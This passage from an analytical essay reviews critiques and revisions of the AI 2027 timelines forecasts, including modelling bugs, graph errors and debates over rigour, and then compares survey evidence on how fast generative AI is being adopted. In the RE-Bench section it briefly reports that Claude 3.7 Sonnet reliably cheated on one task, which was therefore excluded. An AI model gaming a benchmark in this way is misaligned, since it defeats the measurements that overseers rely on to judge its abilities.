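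The other backcast compares the model with METR's measured time horizons. With the bug, the exponential curve fitted them decently and the superexponential curve fitted them badly. Fixing the bug reversed this.

The bug made past research too slow in the model, which lengthened every past doubling. An exponential that doubles every 4.5 months should fit the years before 2024 poorly, since horizons were then doubling about every seven months, but the false slowdown happened to make up the difference. The superexponential curve already has slower doublings in the past, and the bug slowed them further. After Lifland fixed the bug, the superexponential curve fitted the data well. The exponential missed the three earliest points but fitted the points from 2024 onward better than before.

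Lifland wrote that the superexponential curve's good fit was "in significant part due to luck". The team had not run the backcast before publishing the model, and would have found the bug if they had. I think the fit still provides some support, because nobody had adjusted the curve to match the older points, but the support is weak because titotal's quadexp curve fits the same points about as well and makes a very different prediction for 2030.

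Lifland gives less weight to the part of METR's trend before GPT-3.5, because the trend joins three sets of tasks with different properties. GPT-3's official 80% time horizon is two seconds, and he thinks it should be essentially zero. His doubt about the data is reasonable, but it leaves only a few years of history for testing the model.

### The benchmarks-and-gaps method

The forecasters' preferred method starts from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks on which METR scored both people and AIs. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) uses five of the seven tasks, leaving out one because an AI could do well on it by luck and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it. On the remaining tasks, people given eight hours had a median score of 0.66. The best AI result was about 0.6, when the AI could make several attempts and keep the best.

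The method estimates when an AI will reach 1.5, which is roughly what the best human would score. It then adds the time needed to get from there to a superhuman coder, divided into seven gaps. Two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch also gave estimates. The medians, in months at the 2024 pace, were:

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
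| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made tests or feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| An AI company's own specialised work | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Becoming fast and cheap enough | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

After adding up the gaps, the program applies the same research speedup as in the simpler method, so this forecast contained the interpolation bug too.

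titotal thought there was no good way to validate most of these numbers, since they describe technology that doesn't exist yet, and found an inconsistency in one of them. The estimate for large codebases assumed that time horizons would be doubling every three months, but by that stage a superexponential simulation would have them doubling every 1.2 months. Lifland replied that this might be true. In December 2025 he also found a mistake in his own reasoning about speed and cost. He had settled on a gap of 6.9 months, and the corrected calculations gave about nine months from one set of data and 23 from another.

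titotal's main objection concerned the RE-Bench date. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and levels off at a ceiling, to the record scores. They put the ceiling at about 2.0, and the curve then reached 1.5 in 2026. But data from the rising part of such a curve say very little about where it will level off. When titotal let a fitting program choose the ceiling, it concluded that AIs had almost peaked already. A ceiling of 1.4 would mean that they never reached 1.5.

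titotal didn't believe those results, and offered them to show how much depended on the forecasters' guess. Lifland replied that he had based the guess on METR's estimates of the highest achievable scores and on what people had already scored. That seems fair to me. About one human attempt in ten scored above 1.22, so a curve that levels off near 0.6 ignores something we know about the tasks, although a score that people can reach isn't necessarily one that AIs will reach soon.

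Then titotal read the code and found that the curve played no part in the simulation. The forecasters had entered their own date ranges by hand:

| Source | 80% range for reaching 1.5 on RE-Bench |
|---|---|
| Logistic curve | Early 2026 to early 2027 |
| Lifland | September 2025 to January 2031 |
| Jurkovic | August 2025 to November 2026 |

titotal believed that the write-up had left out these hand-set ranges and called this probably the most clear-cut falsehood in it. In fact, the ranges were in a table just below the curve. titotal apologised and withdrew the word "falsehood", while maintaining that a reader would still have thought that the curve's output went into the model.

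Lifland disagreed about what the write-up implied, because it gave a reason for departing from the curve and different forecasters could not have got different ranges from a single fit. But he accepted that the write-up was not fully clear and added a sentence saying that the ranges were only partly based on the curve. His hand-set median for RE-Bench was later than the curve's date, so using the curve directly would have made his forecast earlier.

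titotal also asked why the method needed RE-Bench at all. METR's time horizons were available for current models, and starting from RE-Bench meant guessing what the horizon, the doubling time and the research speedup would be at some later date. Lifland basically agreed and put it down to a lack of time. The team's next model had no RE-Bench step.

### Peter Johnson's critique and the size of the corrections

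The AI Futures Project had offered bounties for criticism of its work and paid titotal and Johnson $500 each. Johnson argued that two assumptions, superexponential growth and AI's help with research, almost determined the forecast by themselves. Once the model includes both, the current ability of AIs hardly affects the result.

He also objected that the model let research accelerate without regard to the supply of research labour or of chips for experiments. He argued that the forecasters were in effect counting the same evidence twice, because they cited the recent acceleration in METR's data as evidence for shrinking doubling times when faster research could already explain it. Lifland defended including both kinds of acceleration on the grounds that they are separate processes, but conceded that the model behaved unreasonably when the starting horizon was very short.

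Lifland then revised the model in an update dated 7 May 2025, which appeared on the website in June. Lifland and Jurkovic's write-up credits Johnson with suggesting or inspiring every change in it. Lifland measured the effect of each change separately:

| Change | Time horizon method | Benchmarks and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to research | 13 months later | 8 months later |
| Superexponential growth more likely to begin at longer horizons | 5 months later | 1 month earlier |
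| Uncertainty about how much progress comes from software | 3 months later | 2 months later |
| A larger starting share for software (55%, up from 50%) | 1 month earlier | 3 months earlier |
| New forecast of growth in research staff | No change | 4 months later |
| New forecast of growth in computing power | No change | 2 months later |
| Uncertainty about how fast doubling times shrink | 1 month later | 1 month later |
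| All changes together | 18 months later | 15 months later |

The separate effects don't add up exactly, partly because each comes from a limited number of random simulations. The largest change addresses Johnson's complaint about labour and chips. In the updated model, labour and computing power combine into research effort, and each doubling of the total effort so far brings the same amount of progress. AI therefore has to contribute more and more to keep progress steady.

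With Lifland's settings, the update moved the time horizon method's median from August 2027 to February 2029. Also fixing the bug titotal found moved it to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Roughly two-thirds of the 27-month shift came from the update, which consisted of changes Johnson prompted and a few small improvements the team thought of on its own.

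Lifland thinks revisions of this size are normal in a young field. One of his examples is Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, an earlier forecast that influenced his own, where correcting some key parameters moves the median from about 2040 to about 2030. But misestimating quantities that are hard to measure is more forgivable than using a formula that gives impossible values for 2022. The simpler model gave a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 a better than even chance before the corrections, but not after them. It still gave the event a substantial probability, which is the claim Lifland defends.

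His own median of 2030 hardly depended on the bug. He had set it later than the models' medians partly because he expected the models to leave out causes of delay, and the corrected model ended up close to his estimate.

### The successor model

On 31 December 2025 the team replaced both methods with a single model, described in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). It forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, an AI that could replace an AI company's entire coding staff. Lifland considers this a somewhat easier milestone than the superhuman coder. The simulation begins in 2012, so every run includes a backcast. The model also separates coding from "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them.

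Lifland's published medians for the coding milestones were:

| Forecast | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025, time horizon method | Superhuman coder | August 2027 |
| April 2025, benchmarks and gaps | Superhuman coder | December 2028 |
| April 2025, his own view | Superhuman coder | 2030 |
| May 2025, time horizon method | Superhuman coder | February 2029 |
| May 2025, benchmarks and gaps | Superhuman coder | March 2030 |
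| December 2025, new model | Automated Coder | Late 2030 |
| December 2025, his own view | Automated Coder | Mid-2032 |

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and Jurkovic both put their personal median forecasts for the superhuman coder at 2028, and the FutureSearch forecasters put theirs at 2033. By December, Kokotajlo had moved to a later date. He still felt the Automated Coder was no more than five years away, but he mostly deferred to the model rather than his intuition.

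The team estimated that its model's median had moved by three to five years, and attributed most of the change to a better treatment of how AI speeds up research before AI can do all the coding. Johnson's largest correction and the bug titotal found both concerned that part of the old model. The AI Futures Project said that changes to the modelling had moved its views more than new evidence about AI had. It didn't say how much of the redesign was due to the critics, so only the 27-month shift in the old model can be confidently credited to them.

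Newspapers made the delay look larger than it was. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the team complained that The Guardian, The Independent, The Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had compared its old most likely year with new medians. The articles also presented the website's default forecast as Kokotajlo's, although it used Lifland's settings. The team accepted some of the blame because it had not displayed its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently.

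Dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) add to the confusion because the team now uses the term for AI that can match the top human experts in practically any kind of mental work, which is a later milestone than automated coding. The gap between the two milestones is a separate forecast. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence, which is more demanding than AGI, would arrive within one year of the Automated Coder, and a 60% chance that it would arrive within three.

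### The 2026 revision

The team's latest forecasts, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), give slightly earlier dates than its previous ones and rely less on time horizons. The team now sees "huge weaknesses" in using horizons to predict when the Automated Coder will arrive, because nobody knows what horizon it would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Disagreement about superexponential growth can also produce very different dates, as titotal showed with the six curves.

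The revision adds two other forecasting methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at those companies. The team gives the uplift method the most weight. In its simplest version, uplift minus one grows exponentially. The original code left out this same subtraction.

Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that the Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. But estimates of present uplift vary widely. METR measured between 1.04 and 1.2 in a study, but thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in an internal survey in April 2026. With Kokotajlo's other two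 estimates unchanged, the Automated Coder would arrive in about 13 months if uplift is now 4, and in about 44 months if it is 1.04.

The growth rate is also uncertain, since much of the evidence for it comes from the same company's surveys. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The team raised this to about three and a half months because the latest model was unusually strong for its date, and Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of deference to colleagues. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* accepts that employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them. If they always exaggerate by the same factor, the growth rate is still right but the starting point is too high.

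Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him basically the same date. He says he guessed the parameters without working out the results in advance. Still, he chose the parameters for all three, and the team acknowledges that it could have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views.

Comparing actual events with the AI 2027 scenario gives another estimate of when the Automated Coder will arrive. The team judged that progress had been 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, which is below the team's range, in early 2028. A colleague who joined the forecast for the first time was more cautious and gave a 60% chance that it would arrive by January 2030.

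The new evidence about uplift and revenue pointed to slightly earlier dates, whereas the critics' corrections had all lengthened the forecast overall. The team also changed what it was forecasting. Its dates now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown, an assumption its members had previously applied inconsistently. The model also now includes the time needed to train a new AI before improved methods can take effect. This affects only the period after the Automated Coder, where it makes the steps to AGI and superintelligence somewhat slower.

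## The published graph and the charge of false rigour

On its website, AI 2027 includes a graph in a note explaining why it forecasts a superhuman coder in early 2027. The graph plots METR's 80% time horizons and a curve that rises through them to tasks lasting years by March 2027. According to the caption, each doubling gets 15% easier. Scott Alexander and Kokotajlo shared versions of the graph online and pointed out that OpenAI's newest models were on or near the curve. Alexander called the curve AI 2027's prediction, while Kokotajlo added that it was still far too early to call.

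### Errors in the graph

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal objected that no version of the timelines model had produced this curve. The code contained no trace of it, and the model shortened each doubling time by 10%, not 15%. The doubling times on the graph didn't shrink by 15% either. The horizon took about a year and a half to go from 8 seconds to 16, then about a year to reach 30, which is a third less time. The graph also didn't list any settings, although Lifland's and Jurkovic's produce different curves.

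Some of the data were wrong too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was plotted at 30 minutes instead of 15, and GPT-2 and GPT-3 were missing. The team told titotal that it had omitted those two because their horizons were too short to be meaningful. In reply, titotal asked why GPT-3's two-second horizon was meaningless if GPT-3.5's eight-second horizon was not, and noted that the curve looked worse with the old models included. Lifland has reasons to distrust METR's oldest data, but he has some of the same doubts about GPT-3.5, which stayed on the graph. Later versions added the missing models and corrected Claude's position. Alexander also posted a graph of 50% horizons labelled as 80% horizons, and corrected it when titotal pointed out the error.

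Lifland explained that the curve was a simplified stand-in for the model. He had drawn it to reach a superhuman coder at roughly the date in the story. It left out AI's help with research, and the higher percentage crudely made up for that. He had planned to replace it with an actual model run but ran out of time.

Months after the critique, the team discovered that the curve was not the one Lifland had meant to draw. The plotting code made each successive doubling of the logarithm of the horizon take less time, when it should have done this for doublings of the horizon itself. Doubling a number's logarithm squares the number. Starting from 8 seconds, three ordinary doublings give 16, 32 and 64 seconds. If the horizon is measured in seconds, three doublings of its logarithm give 64 seconds, then 68 minutes, then more than two working years. The error probably explains why the early doublings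 on the graph shrank faster than the caption implied.

In its December 2025 response, the AI Futures Project apologised for the bug and published a revised graph with real model runs alongside the old curve. It agreed that it should have used a real run in the first place or labelled the curve more clearly. But it thought titotal had exaggerated the problem, because it had never said the graph came from the timelines model and most people who saw the graph online would have taken it to show the path of the story. Zvi also thought the graph served mostly to give a rough idea. However, readers of the website could easily think the curve came from the model, because the note containing the graph began by describing the timelines forecast.

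### The defence that the graph understated the case

titotal was mainly worried that people would see new models landing on the curve and count this in favour of a model that hadn't drawn it. The team replied that the mistake had hurt its own case. In 2025 the published curve ran above the model's central path, so an AI that reached the curve was ahead of what the model predicted. An accurate graph would have made the new results look like stronger evidence for short timelines.

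Measurements from 2025 support this. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that 80% horizons had grown 1.04 times as fast as on the model's central path, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the published curve. Someone who judged AI 2027 by its graph would have thought progress was a third slower than forecast. One reader did something like this in August 2025, when GPT-5's result fell far below the curve. The central path was also a demanding comparison, because the team took it from simulations that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027, five months before the median that method gives with Lifland's settings.

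The close match did not last. On the same path, AIs reach an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. METR's result from November 2026 converts to roughly 3 to 7 hours, 17 to 40 times shorter. The published curve reaches a similar horizon to the model's path at the start of 2027, so it is now far too high as well.

The defence also applies only to results that came in after publication. For earlier years, leaving out GPT-2 and GPT-3 made the curve appear to fit better than it did. New models landed near the curve in 2025, but this could not settle whether growth was faster than exponential, the assumption titotal most doubted. The team accepts that those results were minor evidence, mostly about how fast horizons were doubling at the time.

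### Judgement presented as research

titotal's wider charge was that the team had made a set of guesses look like an empirical forecast. The website offers five supplements of "detailed research supporting these predictions", along with simulation code, and reports that hundreds of people reviewed the text. titotal expected casual readers to see all this and assume that the dates came from solid data, or from a good understanding of what drives AI progress. titotal had no objection to rough models or to science fiction, only to people combining the two and promoting the result on podcasts as rigorous work.

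FutureSearch used the same benchmarks-and-gaps method as Lifland but with its own estimates, so comparing their forecasts is a good test of how much the dates depended on judgement. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* gives FutureSearch's median as January 2032, three years later than Lifland's. After allowing for factors outside the model, FutureSearch moved its median to November 2033. Lifland points out that the team graphed the different forecasts together at the top of the supplement, which might have shown readers how much the choice of numbers mattered.

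titotal also thought the models were too complicated for the evidence. The simpler method had about nine parameters and the preferred one had about five more, while METR had 11 data points. With that much freedom, forecasters can easily build in the answer they already believe. Lifland replied that a forecaster who leaves out an important factor still has to allow for it by intuition, so it is more transparent to put a number on it. This is a reasonable defence of including the numbers, but it also grants that many of them are intuitive, which is what titotal thought casual readers would miss.

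The AI 2027 team denied having claimed more than it knew. The front page calls the scenario a best guess "informed by" trends, war games and expert feedback, and the team pointed to the word "informed". The page also calls the forecasting task impossible and compares it to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go. The team defended its comparison with war games over Taiwan, arguing that armies should base decisions on such games.

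The war game comparison suits the story better than it suits the timelines model. A war game over Taiwan explores what could happen once a war begins, and the players don't need to know when that will be, whereas the timelines model is meant to estimate a date.

For its first eight months, the timelines forecast had no explicit warning about how much it relied on intuition. Lifland was reluctant to add one in June 2025 because he feared that people new to this kind of forecasting would dismiss it as useless. He admitted that this might be motivated reasoning, and that other forecasters' failure to give such warnings had frustrated him.

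In December the team added a disclaimer to Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast saying that it "relies substantially on intuitive judgment" because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively. The note about its most likely year had gone up on the main site in November. The team also reworded several passages that titotal had found misleading. For example, the team now specifies that the "exponential" case is exponential only before AI starts speeding up research. These changes answer much of the complaint about presentation, but they came after almost a million people had visited the website in its first few weeks.

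### What a flawed model is good for

titotal's standard comes from physics, where people generally want a model to have a strong conceptual basis or a good record against existing data before they act on it. titotal thought AI 2027 had neither and was alarmed to see people making life decisions because of it. The critique advises readers to look for plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty about AI, and to avoid actions that could go badly wrong if their expectations turn out to be mistaken.

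The AI Futures Project replied that people have to make such decisions anyway, and that a model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. Lifland's example is the decision whether to go to law school. The costs come early and the benefits are spread over a career, so the decision depends partly on when AGI arrives. Someone who ignores AGI as too speculative is in effect assuming that it is far away, while someone who avoids all costly commitments because the future is uncertain is in effect assuming that it could be close. Lifland would rather make the guess explicit. He might put the chance of AGI during law school at 10% and decide this is low enough to go.

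The example can also show why titotal was worried. Suppose law school is worth G to someone if AGI arrives after they graduate, and costs them L if it arrives before. If p is the probability that it arrives before, they should go when:

(1 − p) × G > p × L

If the chance of AGI is 10%, a reader deciding whether to go to law school should go unless the loss if AGI arrives is more than nine times the gain if it doesn't. The original time horizon method gave a 55% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, and the corrected version gave 30%. A superhuman coder is not AGI, but a reader who used those figures as a rough substitute would need a gain of at least 1.2 times the loss to justify going under the original version, and only 0.4 times under the corrected one. If the gain and loss were equal, the reader would decide against law school using the original figure but go using the corrected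 one.

Lifland would not have made this mistake, because he adjusts his models by intuition and his own median was later than theirs. In April 2025, his intuition was therefore correcting the model. For Kokotajlo, the modelling improved on intuition and was part of the reason he moved his median from 2027 to 2028 before AI 2027 came out. But a reader who had only the model's output would have been worse off than Lifland.

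Some readers went further and argued that a bad model can be worse than no model. One gave the example of the economist Paul Samuelson, who predicted that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one.

Several people complained that titotal criticised the team's probabilities without offering any. titotal refused to propose another model, saying it would also be shaky and would only make people overconfident. The closest titotal came to an alternative is "Slopworld", a scenario about the dangers of mediocre AI written in response to a contest the AI 2027 team ran. titotal specifies that it is not a forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor have a related objection to putting probabilities on AI risks.

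Without any probabilities, though, the advice about robust plans is hard to follow. Lifland asks what "extreme uncertainty" would mean. If it means that AGI is equally likely to arrive in each of the next 1,000 years, the chance of it arriving during a three-year law degree is 0.3%, and nobody needs to change their plans. If it means giving some weight to the views of AI company staff, who often expect AGI soon, the chance is much higher. The team agrees that robust plans are usually a good idea, and thinks they should work in a future like AI 2027 as well as in slower ones.

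That isn't always possible. Someone who wants to work on AI policy might take a government job now if they expect AGI in three years, but spend a decade building expertise if they expect it in 30. A compromise between the two could be a poor plan in either case. titotal's advice works best for decisions that people can easily reverse.

### The argument over the critique's tone

Zvi praised the substance of the critique but disliked its presentation, starting with the word "bad" in the title. He thought titotal's strong disagreement would have been clear without that word, and that the harsh opening and conclusion did not match the careful analysis in between. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, defended the word. He argued that many people read only the title, and that titotal wanted to tell them that a prestigious model did not deserve its prestige. Zvi answered that the title was well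 chosen if the aim was to lower AI 2027's status, but he wished the aim had been different.

Others thought this was a double standard. AI 2027 had also tried to change what people took seriously, with a gripping story and a large publicity campaign, and they doubted Zvi had objected to that. One person who had worked on AI 2027 replied that it had done nothing as crude as calling an opponent's work bad in a title. Another participant would have preferred a title that at least made a concrete claim, such as that the graphs were made up. But the graphs were a small part of the critique, and titotal had argued at length that the whole forecast was bad.

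A more serious concern is that the critique may not have met the standard it set for others. titotal shared the code behind the graphs, invited corrections and withdrew the accusation of "falsehood" when it proved mistaken. But the AI Futures Project found that one of titotal's backcasts made the exponential curve look substantially worse than it should have. Zvi also noticed that titotal claims to be confident that AI cannot improve explosively through better software alone. This is a strong prediction, and the critique gives no argument for it.

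Zvi thought titotal was holding AI forecasting to a standard that only physics can meet. He wrote that the AI 2027 model couldn't be used to land on the moon, but that nobody had claimed it could. He agreed that being the least bad forecast available isn't enough and that a model has to reach some minimum quality to be useful, but he thought this one did. He found a superhuman coder in 2027 entirely plausible, although his own median was substantially later.

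The economist Tyler Cowen took the episode as proof that people who warn of AI catastrophe should submit their work to traditional peer review. Zvi called this absurd, because he considered titotal's public critique to be the peer review, and the team was already fixing the mistakes. One of his readers objected that peer review happens before publication for a good reason, since most people who will ever read AI 2027 read it before these corrections. AI 2027 had many reviewers before publication, but Lifland said that almost none of them had looked at the timelines write-up, and that nobody had raised the problems titotal found.

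## How fast AI is being adopted

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly whatever the timelines model predicts. This claim is partly about the present, so surveys of AI use should help test it. Both sides have cited such surveys since April 2025. Most of the surveys counted how many people use AI, but the argument is mainly about how much they use it and what for.

### The case for slow diffusion

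In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor begin with decisions where mistakes have serious consequences. They had earlier helped compile a list of about 50 uses of "predictive optimisation", which means using machine learning to predict people's futures and making decisions about them on that basis. The list includes predictions of crime, insurance risk and child maltreatment. Most of the systems used decades-old statistical methods, usually regression with a few hand-picked variables. Random forests, a more complex method that combines many decision trees, were rare. None of the systems used transformers, the design behind today's language models.

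Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason for this lag. Their example is a tool made by the hospital software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in Epic's internal tests, but a 2021 study at Michigan Medicine found that it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis. In tests on old records, the tool could therefore rely partly on a diagnosis a doctor had already made, but a doctor who needs a warning hasn't made that diagnosis yet. The study covered one tool in one hospital system, so it doesn't show how medical AI performs in general.

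Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration add further delay, and Narayanan and Kapoor predict that diffusion will stay slow wherever mistakes have serious consequences. They think diffusion in ordinary work is also slower than people assume. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours. The essay puts the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI makes an hour of assisted work about 25% more productive.

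The same survey had made headlines because generative AI seemed to be spreading faster than the personal computer (PC) had. Generative AI reached 40% of adults within two years of the first mass-market product, while PCs reached 20% within three. Narayanan and Kapoor object that PCs were expensive, whereas chatbots are free or cheap, and that the comparison ignores how many hours people spend on each. They think generative AI may have spread much more slowly than PCs, depending on how use is measured.

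Narayanan also uses radiology to show how little a profession can change even as AI becomes capable of its tasks. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. The profession is now forecast to grow for decades, and Narayanan doubts that this is because radiologists still outperform AI at any particular task.

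### The AI 2027 team's figures

The AI Futures Project replied that the 50 systems were a relic of the 2010s, when a hospital that wanted a sepsis predictor had to hold long meetings, pay a vendor millions, hire technicians and train its doctors. Now a doctor who wants ChatGPT's opinion on a treatment plan can just type the plan in, and the hospital may never find out. The group argued that Narayanan and Kapoor were therefore looking at the most cautious institutions, when "the speed of adoption will be determined by the most aggressive".

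The team wrote that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, that AI adoption among legal professionals had risen from 19% to 79% in a year, and that 62% of programmers used AI to help them code, with another 14% planning to start soon.

These figures vary in reliability. The one for doctors comes from a 2024 poll of about 100 members of Sermo, an online network for physicians. The sample is small and limited to doctors who are already active online, so it is a poor guide to the whole profession, although Scott Alexander, a doctor himself, thought the number felt right for the San Francisco Bay Area. The figure for lawyers comes from Clio, a company that sells software to law firms, and counts anyone who used AI for work in any way. The figure for programmers is the most reliable because it comes from a 2024 survey of tens of thousands of people by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer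 site for programmers.

All three figures support the claim that professionals will start using AI without waiting for their institutions, but they don't show how much of the work AI does. The team acknowledged this and argued that hours of use are a bad measure of importance. The average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, for example. The team also pointed to President Trump's tariffs of April 2025, which resembled what four popular AI models recommended when people asked them how to calculate a tariff policy. If a staffer did get the formula from a chatbot, it might have taken one session. The government denied that this happened, and the resemblance doesn't prove it, but the team is right that a few minutes of use can matter a great deal if they inform an important decision.

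The team is less convincing about a study that found AI made programmers slower. In their reply, they called the result "hilarious if true" and argued that if people adopt a harmful tool this quickly, they will adopt a useful one even faster. But the study also shows that people can adopt a tool widely before it helps them, which is a reason not to infer economic effects from the number of users.

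### Deployment and diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the "rapid adoption" camp was confusing deployment, the release of a capability, with diffusion, its actual use. Their most striking example was ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Almost a year after OpenAI released them, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are enthusiastic users, found this "pretty depressing". The figure came from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and covered only people on the free version; among Plus subscribers, the share was 7%. Within days of the release of GPT-5, which chooses between kinds of model automatically, the shares had risen to 7% of free users and 24% of Plus subscribers.

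The example shows that access is different from use, but it is weaker evidence that habits change slowly, because much of the obstacle was a menu that OpenAI could remove overnight. The guide itself says that GPT-5 dramatically increased the use of thinking models, and counts this as a success for better product design.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey, which found that a majority of doctors used AI, including software that transcribes dictated notes. About 12% used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this use sensible because even an unreliable AI can catch errors. They expect malpractice law and professional codes to stop doctors from handing over their decisions to AI.

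The association surveyed more than 1,000 doctors, so its 12% is a better estimate for diagnosis than the Sermo figure of 76%, which covered all kinds of clinical decisions. But the one-point rise was among the slowest in the survey, and the share of doctors using any health AI rose from 38% to 66% in the same year. Doctors were adopting AI quickly for paperwork and slowly for diagnosis, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor's theory predicts. The survey doesn't support a general claim that adoption in medicine is slow.

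The two sides also describe the same use of AI by doctors differently, regardless of how common it is. Alexander wrote that he and his colleagues often ask an AI to check a treatment plan for red flags. He regards this as a deeper use of AI than reading a sepsis score, while Narayanan and Kapoor regard it as a sensible extra check.

The guide also criticized a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, far sooner than other well-known services. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that Facebook, Instagram and Twitter were of little use until a person's friends had joined, that Spotify started as invitation-only, and that Netflix required a subscription and had few titles at first. In *GenAI's adoption puzzle*, Evans makes a similar objection to comparisons with PCs and smartphones, because ChatGPT is a website and nobody has to buy a thousand-dollar device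 to try it. He also asks why so many people who use chatbots every week don't use them every day.

The chart of ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months can't show that the usual obstacles to diffusion have gone, because two months is too short for anyone to have reorganised their work. Narayanan and Kapoor add that ChatGPT had only about 200 million users a year later. That comparison probably overstates the slowdown, because the 100 million was an outside estimate of monthly users, while OpenAI's later announcements counted weekly users.

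Narayanan and Kapoor had attributed the widespread feeling that AI is arriving like a tsunami to a cognitive bias, in which people always think the change they are living through is the biggest. They later conceded this point, writing, "We now realize that we were wrong". High prices and slow connections gave people years to get used to the idea of dial-up internet before they had to decide whether to use it, but new AI capabilities reach everyone at once, so people constantly have to make that decision.

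Kapoor and Narayanan still think this has made diffusion only slightly faster, since most of the time people decide against using a new capability. Their concession therefore explains why change feels fast, but they do not accept that it is fast. The guide includes no measurement to support "slightly", though they promise a full analysis of the speed of diffusion later. In November 2026 they launched a research organisation, STABL, with Rishi Bommasani. Their announcement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), still listed the pace of diffusion among the subjects that need more evidence.

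### Hours of use up to 2026

The best series of measurements comes from the economists whose survey Narayanan and Kapoor had cited. For *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64 in August 2024. According to *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, 39.4% of the more than 5,000 respondents had used generative AI, either at work or at home. This is the source of the 40% figure. Among respondents with jobs, 24.2% had used it for work in the previous week.

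"AI as Normal Technology" quotes an estimate by Bick and colleagues of 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours, which the economists later revised upwards. One revision of their paper gives 1% to 5%, and the October 2025 revision gives 1% to 7%. They now publish a single figure every quarter, which was 4.1% in 2024, so the top of the range that Narayanan and Kapoor used was too low even for the year it described.

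The table combines overall use from Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* with the workplace figures in The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, which the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis publishes:

| US adults aged 18 to 64 | Second half of 2024 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use generative AI for any purpose | 44.6% | 61.8% |
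| Workers who used it for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Share of all work hours in which people used it | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Share of all work hours it saved | 1.6% | 2.2% |

There is still a gap, which Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out, between how many people use generative AI and how much they use it. About 62% of adults use it, but people use it in only about 6% of work hours. The AI 2027 team predicted that the time people spend using AI would "go up quickly". It rose by about half in less than two years, a rate that would double it roughly every two and a half years. The time horizons of the best models have been doubling every few months. The two quantities aren't directly comparable, but capabilities have improved much faster than working habits have changed.

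Most of the increase in hours came from new users. Workers who use AI each week spent roughly 14.5% of their work hours using it in 2024 and 16% in 2026 (a little over six hours of a 40-hour week). These figures are the share of all work hours spent using AI divided by the share of workers who use it each week, which is a fair estimate only if those workers work about as long as everyone else.

Some changes are faster than the averages show. In Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, the share of work hours assisted by generative AI in scientific occupations rose from 3.9% in the second quarter of 2025 to 10.1% a year later. It had been 12.7% the quarter before, so the figures for a single group of occupations are noisy. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* found that ChatGPT messages grew faster than weekly users between June 2024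 and June 2025, which suggests that existing users were using it more.

These surveys also have limits. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* relies on workers' estimates of how many extra hours they would have needed to do the same work without AI, and those estimates may be inaccurate. Respondents may also forget AI built into other software. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* gives spell checking and autocomplete as examples.

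Bick and his co-authors disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor about how AI adoption compares with that of the PC. They conclude that generative AI has spread at work about as fast as the PC did, and that overall it has spread faster than PCs or the internet. They don't adjust for hours or cost, so it remains possible that AI has spread more slowly on some other measure. Even if AI has spread as fast as the PC, that would be consistent with the larger claim of "AI as Normal Technology", because the PC also took decades to change how firms worked.

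### Workplaces and productivity

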